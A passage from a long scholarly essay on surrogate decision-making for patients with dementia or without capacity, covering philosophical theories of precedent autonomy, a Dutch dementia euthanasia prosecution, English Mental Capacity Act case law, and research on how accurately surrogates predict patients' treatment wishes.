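One of Jaworska's examples is Mr. O'Connor, a deeply religious man who had always thought it unacceptable to refuse lifesaving treatment. As Alzheimer's damaged his capacity for complex reasoning, most of his religious beliefs faded. His wife has died, he is grieving, and he says he is ready to die. Jaworska holds that his surrogate should follow what he values now, although it conflicts with the faith he lived by. Attending to the present person can therefore mean withholding lifesaving treatment that his earlier self would have wanted.

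In 2007, Jaworska lowered the threshold from valuing to caring, meaning a strong and lasting pattern of emotional attention to something. If Margo cares about her painting in this sense, the decision should follow her present outlook, and she should get the antibiotics. If she only enjoys painting and cares about nothing else, Jaworska would turn to Margo's earlier values, as Dworkin does. Firlik established that Margo was happy, but happiness alone does not show whether she cares about painting or only enjoys it.

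### What each of them has to concede

Dworkin should concede to Jaworska that step 3 sets too high a standard. Plenty of healthy people have never worked out a view of their lives as a whole, and nobody thinks this deprives them of the right to make their own decisions. Dworkin also needs to weaken step 7. Franklin-Hall, citing the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, points out that a tiny gain in someone's critical interests cannot be worth intense and prolonged pain. Since experiences can sometimes outweigh critical interests, Dworkin has to compare Margo's critical interests with the great deal of happiness she could lose.

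The problem with Jaworska's view is that it lets either the past or the present settle everything. Franklin-Hall illustrates this with Ms. Bell, who always wanted certain heirlooms to stay in the family but now, with dementia, takes joy in giving them to neighbors. At 85 she still cares about making people happy, so on Jaworska's view her old wish has no bearing on what is good for her. If by 88 she no longer cares about anything, her old wish would count again, and a prudent surrogate should perhaps have kept the heirlooms hidden from her during those three years. It is hard to believe that an interest could disappear and come back like this.

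Dresser has to treat a value that someone lost through disease like one she reconsidered and gave up. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie objected that such a patient "did not change her mind, the disease changed her mind". If a grandmother no longer recognizes the grandchildren she was devoted to, her family will not conclude that she has decided they are unimportant. Dresser can reply that this is sad but gives the grandmother no present interest in the grandchildren's visits. That reply is more convincing about Margo, who would lose her life for the sake of a view she no longer holds, than about Mr. Amato. Staff could keep him dressed with almost no burden on him, and few relatives would think they were only doing it for themselves.

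### The Dutch case

In April 2016, a geriatrician in a nursing home in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia. Dutch law has allowed doctors to perform euthanasia since 2002 if the patient makes a voluntary and well-considered request, her suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement, and the doctor meets several other conditions. A written directive can replace the request when a patient can no longer express her will. No doctor has to perform euthanasia.

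Buijsen (2022), in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, reports that the woman's mother had spent many years in a nursing home with dementia, and that the woman was determined to avoid the same fate. Shortly after her own diagnosis, four years before her death, she wrote that she wanted euthanasia while she was "still somewhat competent" and could no longer live at home with her husband. In January 2015 she changed this to "when I consider the time right" and added that it should be at her request. Later that year she often said at home that she wanted to die, but always added "but not now".

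After she moved into the nursing home, her husband asked the geriatrician to act on the directive. When the geriatrician asked the woman whether she wanted to die, she replied more than once that it was not that bad yet. The geriatrician consulted two independent doctors, discussed the plan with the husband and daughter, and secretly put a sedative in the woman's coffee. The woman drew back when the geriatrician inserted the drip. She woke during the injection and tried to sit up, and her family helped hold her down while the geriatrician gave the rest of the drug.

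The regional review committee accepted that the geriatrician could reasonably believe the woman's suffering was unbearable, even though the woman had better moments. But it found the two versions of the woman's directive contradictory and thought the geriatrician should have been more cautious, since death is irreversible, and should have stopped when the woman resisted. A disciplinary board reprimanded the geriatrician, partly because she had never tried to discuss her plan with the patient, and an appeal board reduced the reprimand to a warning. Prosecutors also brought the first criminal case against a doctor under the 2002 act. The District Court in The Hague ruled in the geriatrician's favor on September 11, 2019 (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2019, *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002*). The judges reasoned that a directive would be useless if a patient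 who lacked capacity always had to confirm it.

On April 21, 2020, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld that judgment and set aside the disciplinary warning. The court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* explains that the patient must have specifically asked to be given euthanasia if advanced dementia left her unable to express her will. Her doctor may interpret an unclear request in light of other evidence about her intentions. The doctor must still establish that she is suffering unbearably and should consult two independent doctors instead of one. If the patient's words or behavior show that her condition is not the one she described in her request, the doctor may not go ahead. But Buijsen reports that the judges also held that what a patient says after she can no longer form a will on the matter does not automatically withdraw her request.

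That last point closely resembles Dworkin's step 5. A patient with advanced dementia who says "not now" is, in this respect, like the deranged Jehovah's Witness asking for blood. Like Dworkin, the judges also required a written decision about dementia, but they gave doctors more room to interpret it than he seems to.

The ruling departs from Dworkin by requiring unbearable suffering. For Dworkin, an earlier decision has authority even if following it is bad for the patient as she is now. Under the Dutch ruling, a doctor could not end Margo's life, whatever she had written, because she is happy. The suffering requirement gives the present patient much of the protection that Dresser wanted. The ruling also permits doctors to act on a directive but does not oblige them to, so it creates no right to have one's directive carried out. Because it concerns euthanasia, it does not resolve Dworkin's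 original question about refusing antibiotics. *No (true) right to die* notes that advance refusals of treatment are largely accepted, while euthanasia on the basis of a directive is much more controversial.

The judges left Jaworska's question largely unexplored. A woman who says that things are not that bad yet may be comparing her present life with a standard she still holds, which sounds more like a judgment than a passing mood. But she may have had little idea what the geriatrician was asking. A conversation could have provided some evidence either way, which is a good reason to think the disciplinary board was right to criticize the doctor for not attempting one. Buijsen objects that the Supreme Court relied on parliamentary records from twenty years earlier and never mentioned the rights to life and private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

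*More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (DutchNews.nl, November 2020) reported that the ruling had led to less strict guidance for doctors. But euthanasia on the basis of a directive has remained rare. According to *No (true) right to die*, six people with advanced dementia received it in 2022, compared with 282 people with dementia who still had the capacity to ask for euthanasia. *Euthanasia in advanced dementia*, a study of fourteen directive-based cases, found that those involved tried to reconcile the patient's past autonomy, present expressions and observable suffering, and that agreement among them was important.

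### Later work on welfare in dementia

Philosophers have since looked for ways to count both past and present values. Franklin-Hall first asks why old values normally stop counting. Parfit, who wanted to be a poet when he was young, doubted that his early wish gave him any reason to write poems after he had lost interest, though some philosophers think that satisfying past desires benefits people. Franklin-Hall argues that a healthy adult can be asked to explain why she no longer holds a value, so others should treat her present view as a revision of the old one. On this account, if dementia has left her unable to understand why she ever held the value, she has not revised it, and it remains one of her interests alongside whatever she cares about now.

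When the person's past and present points of view conflict, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining her as she was just before her illness, watching her present life with sympathy and knowing that she will soon live it, and asking what she would want for herself. This is close to substituted judgment and has the same problem, that several answers may be equally plausible. Franklin-Hall admits that the test may seem to favor the past self, but he sees no alternative, because only the past self can understand both points of view. He also limits his claim to what is good for the person. A surrogate could agree that an old value still matters and yet refuse to impose it on someone who would find this distressing.

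In 2020, Emily Walsh warned against assuming that dementia only damages people's judgment. Living with dementia may also teach them something their earlier selves could not have known, so some of their new preferences may reflect experience. Christine Bryden, who has lived with dementia for many years, writes that she finds meaning in the present moment and does not base her identity on past events. Franklin-Hall accepts Walsh's point in part, but he thinks surrogates can sometimes tell such learning from damage, for example when a patient stops caring about the people she loved. *Advance decisions in dementia* defends present choices by arguing that people with dementia keep some right to autonomy because of the sense of liberty it gives them. This would be a reason to listen to Margo even if Dworkin were right that she cannot shape her life as a whole.

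Graham extends the problem to patients who appear to be unconscious. Brain imaging suggests that up to 15 percent of patients carefully diagnosed as vegetative are aware, and some have even answered yes-or-no questions by changing their brain activity. Graham argues that such patients may have developed new values, so their surrogates should consider how they are likely to experience their condition now. This weakens an assumption that the early American cases relied on, that following a vegetative patient's old wishes cannot harm her.

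Ruth can afford either her old monthly gift to charity or a room with a garden. Dworkin thought that precedent autonomy supports following a living will that sends a man's property to charity instead of spending it on his care. Ruth left no such instruction, so his argument from autonomy gives her surrogate no reason to keep paying. His argument from welfare does, if Ruth saw generosity as part of what made her life good, because he would rank that critical interest above her enjoyment of the garden. Dresser would choose the garden, which Ruth can still enjoy, over a charity that no longer means anything to her. Jaworska would ask whether Ruth still believes in helping people. If she does, her surrogate has to weigh that conviction against her love of gardens, as for anyone who cares about two things and can afford only one, and might send a smaller sum to a cause that Ruth can still recognize.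 If Ruth has lost the conviction but cares about gardens, Jaworska would choose the room.

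## 1989 to 2026: how English law brought the person's wishes into best interests

American courts put substituted judgment ahead of best interests, while English judges kept best interests as the single standard and gradually changed its meaning. In 1989 it meant roughly what a responsible doctor would think right. In 2015 a judge held that amputating a man's foot to save his life was not in his best interests, largely because the man so firmly opposed it.

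### When doctors set the standard

*Re F* (1989) concerned the sterilization of a woman with learning disabilities. She could not consent, and because she was an adult, nobody else had the legal power to consent for her. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that doctors may treat such a patient without consent if the treatment is in her best interests. In *The place of wishes and feelings in best interests decisions*, Series (2016) explains that the judges measured best interests by the *Bolam* test from the law of negligence, under which a doctor acts properly if a responsible body of doctors in the same specialty would do the same. Series finds it striking that the judges said so little about F's own view of the operation.

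The *Bolam* test is a poor guide to what is best for someone, because responsible doctors disagree and several incompatible treatments can pass it. The Court of Appeal acknowledged this in 2000, noting that logically only one option can be best. By then judges had started to draw up a "balance sheet" of each option's benefits and burdens, including social and emotional effects as well as medical ones.

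Anthony Bland had been in a vegetative state since the Hillsborough stadium disaster of 1989, and his hospital wanted to stop feeding him through a tube. An American court would have asked whether he would have refused the tube, but in *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), Lord Goff said that this test was not part of English law for adults without capacity. He asked whether it was in Bland's best interests to prolong his life by this treatment, which he insisted was a different question from whether it was in Bland's best interests to die. Goff did not need to know anything about Bland's values to decide that the doctors could stop, because he thought the feeding had no therapeutic purpose for a patient who was unconscious and would not improve.

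Other judges found that values could matter even for a patient with no awareness. *Mental Capacity Law, Autonomy, and Best Interests* (Coggon, 2016) discusses Mrs. Ahsan, a Muslim woman in a vegetative state whose family wanted her to live at home with them, in accordance with Islamic values. She had never expressed a view about this and would never know where she was. Judge Hegarty nevertheless agreed with the family, because of the values Mrs. Ahsan had held when she had capacity. This reasoning is close to Dworkin's claim that an event can serve a person's critical interests without her noticing it.

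### Section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, considered substituted judgment in the 1990s and decided against a pure version of it. According to Series, the Commission reasoned that a past remark is not the same as a decision made in advance, and that past and present wishes may conflict. It also reasoned that if a person never had capacity, the surrogate's own view of what is good for him will inevitably influence the answer, and that some people have been notoriously bad judges of certain matters. But the Commission thought that putting oneself in the person's shoes was an important mark of respect, so in 1995 it recommended a best-interests test with "a strong element of 'substituted judgment'".

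Parliament followed this advice closely in section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which is mostly a procedure. The decision-maker may be a carer, a doctor or a judge. She must consider all the relevant circumstances, and in particular she must:

1. Consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity, and when.
2. Encourage him to take part in the decision as fully as is practicable.
3. Not be motivated by a desire to bring about his death, if the decision is about life-sustaining treatment.
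4. Consider, as far as she can find out, his past and present wishes and feelings (especially anything relevant he wrote while he had capacity), the beliefs and values that would probably influence him if he had capacity, and anything else he would probably take into account.
5. Consult his carers and other people interested in his welfare, where this is practicable and appropriate, about what would be best for him and especially about his wishes and values.

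Section 4 does not rank these considerations, and the government's Explanatory Notes say that none has more weight or priority than another. Someone other than a court complies with the section if she follows the procedure and reasonably believes that her decision is in the person's best interests. Two conscientious carers could therefore lawfully make opposite decisions about the same man.

The best interests standard does not apply when a patient has made a valid advance refusal of the treatment. Doctors must obey that refusal as they would one from a patient with capacity. But a refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be in writing and witnessed, so what a patient once told his family counts only as evidence under section 4.

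### David James and the patient's point of view

David James, a professional musician for more than fifty years, went into the hospital in May 2012 with a problem his doctors soon solved. He caught an infection there and was still on a ventilator in December. He had survived a stroke and a cardiac arrest, and doctors thought it extremely unlikely he would ever leave critical care. He could no longer make medical decisions, but he kissed his wife when she leaned toward him and smiled as he turned the pages of a newspaper.

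The hospital asked the Court of Protection, the specialist court for people without capacity, to declare that three treatments would not be in his best interests if his condition worsened: strong drugs to raise his blood pressure, a machine to filter his blood, and resuscitation if his heart stopped. His doctors all agreed with this. His family said he enjoyed their visits and would want to fight on, as he had with cancer.

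Mr Justice Peter Jackson refused to make the declaration. The Court of Appeal made it about two weeks later, after James had deteriorated badly. He died on December 31. Two of the appeal judges reasoned that treatment was futile unless it had a real prospect of curing or relieving the underlying illness, and that James's wishes had to give way to his medical interests. The third started from his wishes but thought that, if there was doubt, the court should assume he would want what a reasonable person would want.

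His widow appealed to the Supreme Court, where Hale (2013), in *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James*, rejected both lines of reasoning for a unanimous court. Treatment that does a patient some good is not futile, even if it has no effect on his disease. A patient "recovers" if he regains a life that he would consider worthwhile, even if he is not healthy. A decision-maker has to consider his welfare in the widest sense, including his social and psychological welfare, and try to see the treatment from his point of view, not a reasonable patient's. For example, she wrote that it cannot be in someone's best interests to serve him food he dislikes when other food is equally nutritious.

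Hale did not say that a patient's wishes must prevail. She noted that even people with capacity cannot always have what they want, and that James's earlier views might have changed under the strain of his illness. The lawyers had agreed only that he would probably want treatment until it became hopeless, which left open whether it had become hopeless. She concluded that Jackson had used the right test on the evidence he had, but that the Court of Appeal had been right to make the declaration on the newer evidence. James's widow therefore lost her appeal, although Hale had accepted her argument about the law.

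### Mr. B's foot and Paul Briggs's feeding tube

Peter Jackson went further two years later. Mr. B, who was 73, had diabetes and a long-standing mental illness, and had heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary for many years. An ulcer on his foot had become so badly infected that he would probably die within days unless surgeons amputated. If they did, he might live about three years, although the doctor who gave this estimate called it a guess. He lacked capacity because he could not weigh the medical evidence and believed his leg would heal if he could use it.

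The hospital argued that the wishes of a person without capacity deserve less weight in principle, and that Mr. B's religious beliefs deserved very little because they were so closely connected to his illness. The Official Solicitor, who represents people without capacity in court, gave his wishes more weight but still supported the operation, though very narrowly. An independent psychiatrist had also narrowly favored operating, but admitted at the hearing that he did not know whether the reasons for it outweighed the reasons against.

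In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B*, Jackson (2015) visited Mr. B in the hospital before deciding whether to authorize an amputation. Mr. B told him that he was not afraid of dying and did not want the operation even if he was going to die. Jackson refused to authorize it. He held that there is "no theoretical limit" to the weight that the wishes of a person without capacity can have, and that a judge should not automatically discount them. Everyone agreed that a person with capacity could reasonably refuse the amputation, so Jackson thought it wrong for Mr. B to lose that option because of his disability.

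But Jackson had other reasons too. Doctors would have had to sedate Mr. B to overcome his resistance, and his missing foot would have reminded him every day that they had ignored him. He would never have lived in his own flat again and would probably have gone to a nursing home, which he dreaded because his partner had died in one. So his opposition counted both because his wishes deserved respect and because overriding them would have made him miserable. If a younger man had opposed an operation that would restore him to an ordinary life, the same approach could easily have led to the opposite result.

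Jackson did not use substituted judgment either. A Mr. B with capacity would have known that his leg was not going to heal, and he might not have heard angels. Jackson thought imagining him without his illness made no more sense than imagining an "unmusical Mozart". He had been more willing to imagine a different person in 2012, when he had to decide whether doctors could feed a woman with severe anorexia against her wishes. Coggon notes that she had once started a medical degree, and Jackson considered what she might have valued if she had become a doctor.

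In *Briggs v Briggs* (2016), by contrast, the judge's reasoning was very close to substituted judgment. Paul Briggs, a police officer, had been minimally conscious since a road collision in 2015. His wife asked for his tube feeding to stop, and his doctors disagreed. Mr Justice Charles found from the family's evidence that Briggs would have refused the feeding. He held that if a court can tell with enough certainty what a person would have decided, that decision should generally prevail, even over the strong presumption in favor of keeping that person alive. He ruled that the feeding was not in Briggs's best interests. Five years earlier, in *Re M*, Mr Justice Baker had heard from relatives that another minimally conscious patient would not have wanted to live as she did. He declined to give her earlier views full weight and ruled that her feeding should continue.

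A court can also rely on a patient's values to continue life-sustaining treatment against medical advice. In 2025, a hospital wanted to stop tube feeding a man known as YD. The Open Justice Court of Protection Project's *Commentary on Re YD (Refusal of Withdrawal of Treatment)* (2025) reports that his consultant and an independent expert both testified that continued feeding was not in his best interests, while his two partners and a close friend said he would want it. Mrs Justice Theis ruled that it should continue, and Mental Health Law Online's summary of *Hillingdon Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v YD* attributes her decision largely to his past spiritual beliefs. The decision was easier than the one about Briggs because YD's values and the presumption in favor of life supported the same result.

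### Wills, gifts and the wide sense of best interests

In cases about money, English judges had been using substituted judgment all along. When they made a will for someone without capacity, they tried to make the one he would have made himself. In *Re P* (2009), Mr Justice Lewison held that the 2005 Act had changed this, and that a court must now make the will that is in the person's best interests. Although a will takes effect only after the person dies, Lewison reasoned that most people have an interest in being remembered with affection, as someone who did the right thing by their family. Lord Eldon had reasoned similarly in 1816, when he suggested that a gift to Hinde's relatives would spare Hinde the disgrace of seeing them beg.

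Lewison also rejected a presumption that another judge, Hazel Marshall, had proposed in 2008. It favored carrying out a person's wishes if they were not irrational, impracticable or irresponsible, unless doing so would harm the person enough to outweigh those wishes. Series reports that later judges rejected it too.

But a year after *Re P*, Mr Justice Morgan's decision in *Re G(TJ)* (2010) made what a person would have done relevant again. He had to decide whether an elderly woman's money could go on supporting her adult daughter, and he approved the payments mainly because the mother would have wanted to make them if she had had capacity. He still called this a decision about her best interests, but accepted that what she would have chosen could be a large part of them.

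"Best interests" has a narrow and a wide sense in these cases. The narrow sense covers what makes a person's own life go better, such as comfort, health and company, while the wide sense also includes the good of other people and causes she cares about. The Law Commission had the wide sense in mind when it said that a decision-maker could consider a person's "altruistic sentiments and concern for others". Fritz (2016), in *Can 'Best Interests' derail the trolley?*, gives the example of a mother who had lost capacity and had money from a legal settlement. Mr Justice Baker allowed some of it to pay for her children's nanny, although this left less for her own care, because he considered her responsibilities to her children part of her interests.

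Judges need evidence of a person's own values to use the wide sense. Otherwise they may attribute someone else's values to that person. In *Re Y*, Mr Justice Connell allowed doctors to take bone marrow from a woman with extremely limited understanding and give it to her sister. Coggon objects that the judge attributed her family's values to her, although she had never been able to hold such values. Fritz points out that the procedure was very low risk, that there was no evidence Y objected, and that she might benefit in some way. Those are good reasons to allow it, but they concern her welfare rather than her values, as did the Kentucky judges' reasons for approving the kidney donation in *Strunk*.

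Ruth's forty years of monthly gifts are much better evidence. Section 12 of the Act allows an attorney who manages someone's money to give to a charity that the person used to support, as long as the amount is not unreasonable in the circumstances, particularly given the size of the person's estate. Ruth's gift is a tenth of her income, which might well be reasonable for a woman with nothing else to spend it on. But her attorney must also act in her best interests, and so must consider the room with a garden. Both the gift and the room serve Ruth's interests in the wide sense, and section 4 does not specify which matters more.

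### EF, who wanted to live and to stay at home

EF, a 44-year-old man with Down's syndrome, had lived with his father all his life. His kidneys had failed, and he needed about four hours of dialysis three times a week. In November 2024 the Court of Protection let him go home from the hospital on condition that his father took him to every session. *P removed to residential care due to father's non-compliance with orders* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the hospital's figures for part of the following summer, EF missed 11 of 40 sessions and left more than half of them early. His doctors warned that he could die suddenly.

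EF's father did not believe that EF had kidney disease. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust v EF & Ors* (2025), a summary of the case by barristers, EF did not want to have dialysis in the hospital or move away from his father, who had considerable influence over his views. On December 19, 2025, Mr Justice McKendrick authorized the local council to move EF to supported housing about two miles away.

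EF's barrister, Debra Powell, had asked his father whether EF hated dialysis so much that he would rather die. The father said no, and agreed that EF would want to live. McKendrick accepted this and wrote that EF's "wishes and feelings are to live", which conflicted with his wish to stay at home. He acknowledged that EF would miss his father, would have to depend on strangers and might suffer psychological harm, but gave very great weight to reducing the risk of an early death. He said that without the problem of dialysis, a court would probably not have separated EF from his father, given how strongly EF felt. He refused to let the police help with the move because they would frighten EF.

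After two attempts to move EF failed in early January 2026, McKendrick held another hearing on January 14. The father said he had not read the December judgment. McKendrick authorized carers to take EF to his new home that day, after a meal at McDonald's.

To some extent, the judge did override EF's wishes to protect his welfare. But EF and Mr. B had different attitudes to death. Mr. B said he would refuse the operation even if refusing killed him. EF enjoyed football and snooker, and nobody suggested that he would accept death to avoid dialysis. McKendrick's evidence that EF wished to live was rather thin, though, because it came from EF's father under cross-examination, and almost anyone would say the same about someone they loved. A judge who relied on such a general wish in every case could justify nearly any treatment that prolongs life.

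Series noticed in 2016 that the people whose wishes judges overrode often had learning disabilities. In one case, a judge removed an autistic man from his mother's care against his wishes so that he could live more independently. In another, a judge authorized officials to enter a woman's home by force and doctors to sterilize her, because another pregnancy would have put her health at serious risk. Series suggests that judges may see these people's values as less authentic because they were formed without capacity. She mentions only a few cases and recommends further research, but EF's case fits the pattern.

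### A choice among the options on offer

A judge may know what someone wants but be unable to provide it. In *N v ACCG* (2017), parents wanted their son to have care that the public body responsible for him would not fund. The Supreme Court held that the Court of Protection has no more power than the person himself would have to make others do what is best for him, and can choose only among the "available options". This follows from the rule that a patient may refuse treatment but cannot order a doctor to provide it. Coggon points out that people with capacity face the same limit. But they can at least move or look for another provider, while a man detained in hospital depends on others to find him somewhere better.

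Birchley and Finnerty (2026) studied what this means in practice in *Freedom isn't free*, using interviews and group discussions held between October 2021 and October 2023 with 27 patients, relatives and health professionals and 38 lawyers. One lawyer had clients who had spent decades in hospital because no provider in the community could or would take them, or because nobody would pay for their care there. Another thought it insulting to say that a care home was "best" for an old person who did not want to live there, when the real reason was a lack of money for care at home. This lawyer preferred "least worst option", the same words Powell used about moving EF. Local councils, which provide most social care, lost about 40 percent of their funding between 2010 and 2020.

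Shortages also affect the procedure that section 4 lays down. Social workers with too many cases did not know their clients well, and a junior doctor described having to decide quickly whether to treat each of twenty patients on a ward. Judges are more willing to intervene over procedure. When police officers restrained an autistic man without properly consulting his carers, the Court of Appeal held that the Act gave them no defense. Birchley and Finnerty conclude that people without capacity can challenge a bad procedure much more easily than a bad set of options. Their interviews cannot show how common these problems are, and lawyers mostly see cases that have gone wrong, but the patients and professionals interviewed described the same shortages.

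### Is this substituted judgment under another name?

Coggon argues that, properly understood, English law already requires decision-makers to give a patient's considered values the same weight whether or not she has capacity. When they know those values, deciding in her best interests can simply mean deciding as she would have. Fritz calls the choice between best interests and substituted judgment a false dichotomy, because a proper assessment of best interests includes a substituted judgment. *Briggs* is the best evidence for this reading, because Charles J reached the result that an American court would probably have reached, for much the same reason.

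Series, who is more skeptical, thinks judges' attitudes have changed more than the law has, and that the weight of a person's wishes still depends largely on who is deciding. Hale called wishes and values only "a component" of the right choice, which is roughly what the Law Commission had intended in 1995. Even Jackson, who gave Mr. B's wishes so much weight, said that in other cases the person's wishes might deserve little or none.

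Coggon's reading works well for people like Briggs, who once had capacity, left clear evidence of their values and express no contrary wishes now. Coggon does not extend it to patients whose past and present values conflict, and he thinks English law would favor Margo's present values over her old ones. His reading also does not explain the decisions about Mr. B or EF. Jackson followed the wishes Mr. B had at the time, without asking what he would want with full capacity. McKendrick justified moving EF mainly by the length and quality of EF's life, although a surrogate using substituted judgment might well have moved him too, since a man who understood dialysis and wanted to live would probably accept it.

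Some critics want to remove this discretion. They argue that if others can establish what a person authentically wants, nobody should ever override it. Best interests would then apply only to people whose wishes cannot be known, such as a stranger who arrives at a hospital unconscious. The UN committee that monitors the disability convention rejects best interests for adults altogether. The critics' argument has force because a person with capacity does not have to show that her choice is good for her, and a surrogate who knows what someone wants but still asks whether it is best for him can impose her own values.

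But wishes are seldom simply known or unknown. James's family knew that he would want to fight on, but not at what point he would have stopped. EF had two strong wishes and could satisfy only one. Series expects that under such a rule, lawyers would argue about whether a wish was authentic, and a judge who disliked the wish could decide that it was not. EF's father had so much influence over him that a judge could have decided EF's refusal of dialysis was not authentic.

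A presumption in favor of the person's wishes would be less drastic, and reformers have proposed adding one to the Act. Alex Ruck Keene and Cressida Auckland, whom Series cites, would require a stronger justification the further a decision departs from what the person wants. In Mr. B's case, Jackson opposed a presumption because he thought lawyers would only argue about what counts as a good reason to depart from it. They probably would, but a judge would then have to explain why a particular danger outweighed the person's wishes, which Series complains judges often leave unclear.

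## 1990s to 2020s: whether surrogates know what patients want, and how the theory was revised

When Mr Justice Charles ruled that Paul Briggs would have refused tube feeding, he relied on what Briggs's family told him. American surrogates often have only their own knowledge of the patient to go on. Judges and legislators trusted this kind of knowledge long before researchers began to test it properly, in about 1990. The researchers found that surrogates are wrong about a patient's choices roughly a third of the time. Some ethicists concluded that medicine should give up substituted judgment. Others wanted surrogates to work from the patient's values instead of predicting choices.

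### The same questions, answered separately

Researchers cannot check a surrogate's decision against what an unconscious patient would have chosen, so they recruit patients who still have capacity, along with the people who would decide for them. They describe an illness that would leave the patient unable to decide, and ask each patient which treatments they would want. The surrogate predicts the patient's answers without hearing them, and the researchers count how often the predictions are correct. In *Substituted judgment: How accurate are proxy predictions?* (1991), chronically ill elderly patients said whether they would want resuscitation in their current health and if they had progressive dementia. The researchers compared these answers with the views of close relatives and primary care providers.

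*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies of this kind, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and those who had already discussed treatment with the patient did no better than those who had not. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reports a median accuracy of 71 percent across studies that asked about dementia and other cognitive impairment. The middle half of the results lay between 64 and 75 percent, and the full range was 33 to 100 percent.

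More than 90 percent of the scenarios in the 2006 review concerned treatment that a patient needed to stay alive, so the 68 percent figure is weak evidence of how well a daughter can predict where her father would want to live or what he would do with his money. The scenarios were also imaginary, and the same three researchers suspected that surrogates do worse in real cases, when they are frightened and grieving. But surrogates might also do better in real cases, because they can ask doctors about an actual illness, whereas two people can easily picture a short written scenario differently. No experiment can settle this, because in a real case the patient cannot say whether the surrogate is right.

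### Directives and conversations

The obvious remedy is for patients to write down what they want and talk about it. Ditto and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial, reported in *Advance directives as acts of communication* (2001). They recruited 401 outpatients aged 65 or older, each with a surrogate the patient had chosen, usually a spouse or child. Every surrogate predicted the patient's wishes about four treatments in nine illnesses. One group had no help, while surrogates in the other four first read a directive the patient had filled in. The directive set out either choices for particular scenarios or more general values. In two of these four groups, surrogates also discussed it with the patient.

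None of this made surrogates significantly more accurate, for any illness or any treatment. But where the patient had not written a directive before, discussion made pairs more comfortable and made them feel that the surrogate understood the patient better. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, similarly concludes from earlier research that discussions seem mainly to make surrogates less likely to say that they do not know what the patient wants. This may comfort a family, but it may also be harmful, because a surrogate who admits that she does not know will probably look harder for evidence.

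Some smaller studies suggest that conversation can help. The dementia review describes a 1994 study of 50 pairs, by Daniel Sulmasy and colleagues, in which surrogates who had already discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate, though these pairs may also have been closer to begin with. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss her values with a researcher. Ditto's trial deserves more weight because it was much larger and assigned the conversations at random, but it does not rule out that some kinds of conversation help.

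Knowing what a patient wants helps only if someone acts on it. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (2026) cites a multi-hospital study in which the care orders in patients' records matched their expressed preferences only 30.2 percent of the time.

### What 68 percent is worth

A surrogate can score 68 percent while knowing almost nothing about the patient. Suppose patients refuse treatment in 70 percent of scenarios, and surrogates predict refusal in a random 70 percent. Both will say no in 49 percent of cases (0.7 × 0.7) and yes in 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3), so they will agree 58 percent of the time by chance.

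Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. It takes the improvement over chance and divides it by the largest improvement possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example kappa is (0.68 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.24, so the surrogates are only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A stranger who predicted refusal every time would be right in 70 percent of cases, compared with 68 percent for the surrogates.

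The refusal rate in this example is invented, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Share of scenarios in which patients refuse and surrogates predict refusal | Agreement by chance | Kappa if actual agreement is 68% | Accuracy of always predicting refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.36 | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 0.33 | 60% |
| 70% | 58% | 0.24 | 70% |
| 80% | 68% | 0 | 80% |

If patients refused 80 percent of the time, an accuracy of 68 percent would be no better than chance. Real refusal rates vary from one scenario to another, so the pooled figure of 68 percent can't be converted into a single kappa.

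Several researchers have tested directly whether surrogates predict better than a stranger could. In *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000) used answers from 401 pairs of patients and surrogates and found that surrogates did no better than a model that predicted the majority's choice for everyone. In *Predicting Elderly Outpatients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time*, Houts, Smucker and colleagues (2002) followed healthy older outpatients for two years and found that the majority's choice predicted their preferences better than surrogates did.

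Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a simple rule based on opinion surveys. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and does not want it otherwise. They applied it to the published scenarios that gave enough information to do so. The rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases and surrogates were right in 78.4 percent. Surrogates probably did better than 68 percent here because these scenarios were easier. Other researchers later developed this idea into software.

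But the rule and the surrogates may be right about different patients. A rule that always predicts the majority's choice is wrong about every patient in the minority, whereas a surrogate might predict some of those patients' choices correctly and make a few more mistakes about the majority. If everyone wanted the same treatment, doctors could provide it without asking a surrogate, so substituted judgment matters most to people whose views are unusual.

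In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) interviewed 200 patients in a Michigan emergency department and the person each would want as a surrogate. One question was whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Patients and surrogates gave the same answer in 96 percent of pairs, but chance alone would have produced 95 percent agreement, because 195 of the patients and 195 of the surrogates said yes. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.18. Five patients would have refused the drug, and only one of them had a surrogate who also said no.

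Bryant and colleagues think kappa is misleading here because it can be very low when nearly everyone gives the same answer. They prefer AC1, a statistic that attributes much less of the agreement to luck and comes out at 0.96. A hospital can rely on AC1 to judge how often a surrogate's consent to this drug will match the patient's wishes. Someone with unusual views who wonders whether her husband would recognize them should give more weight to kappa, though five patients are too few to establish much.

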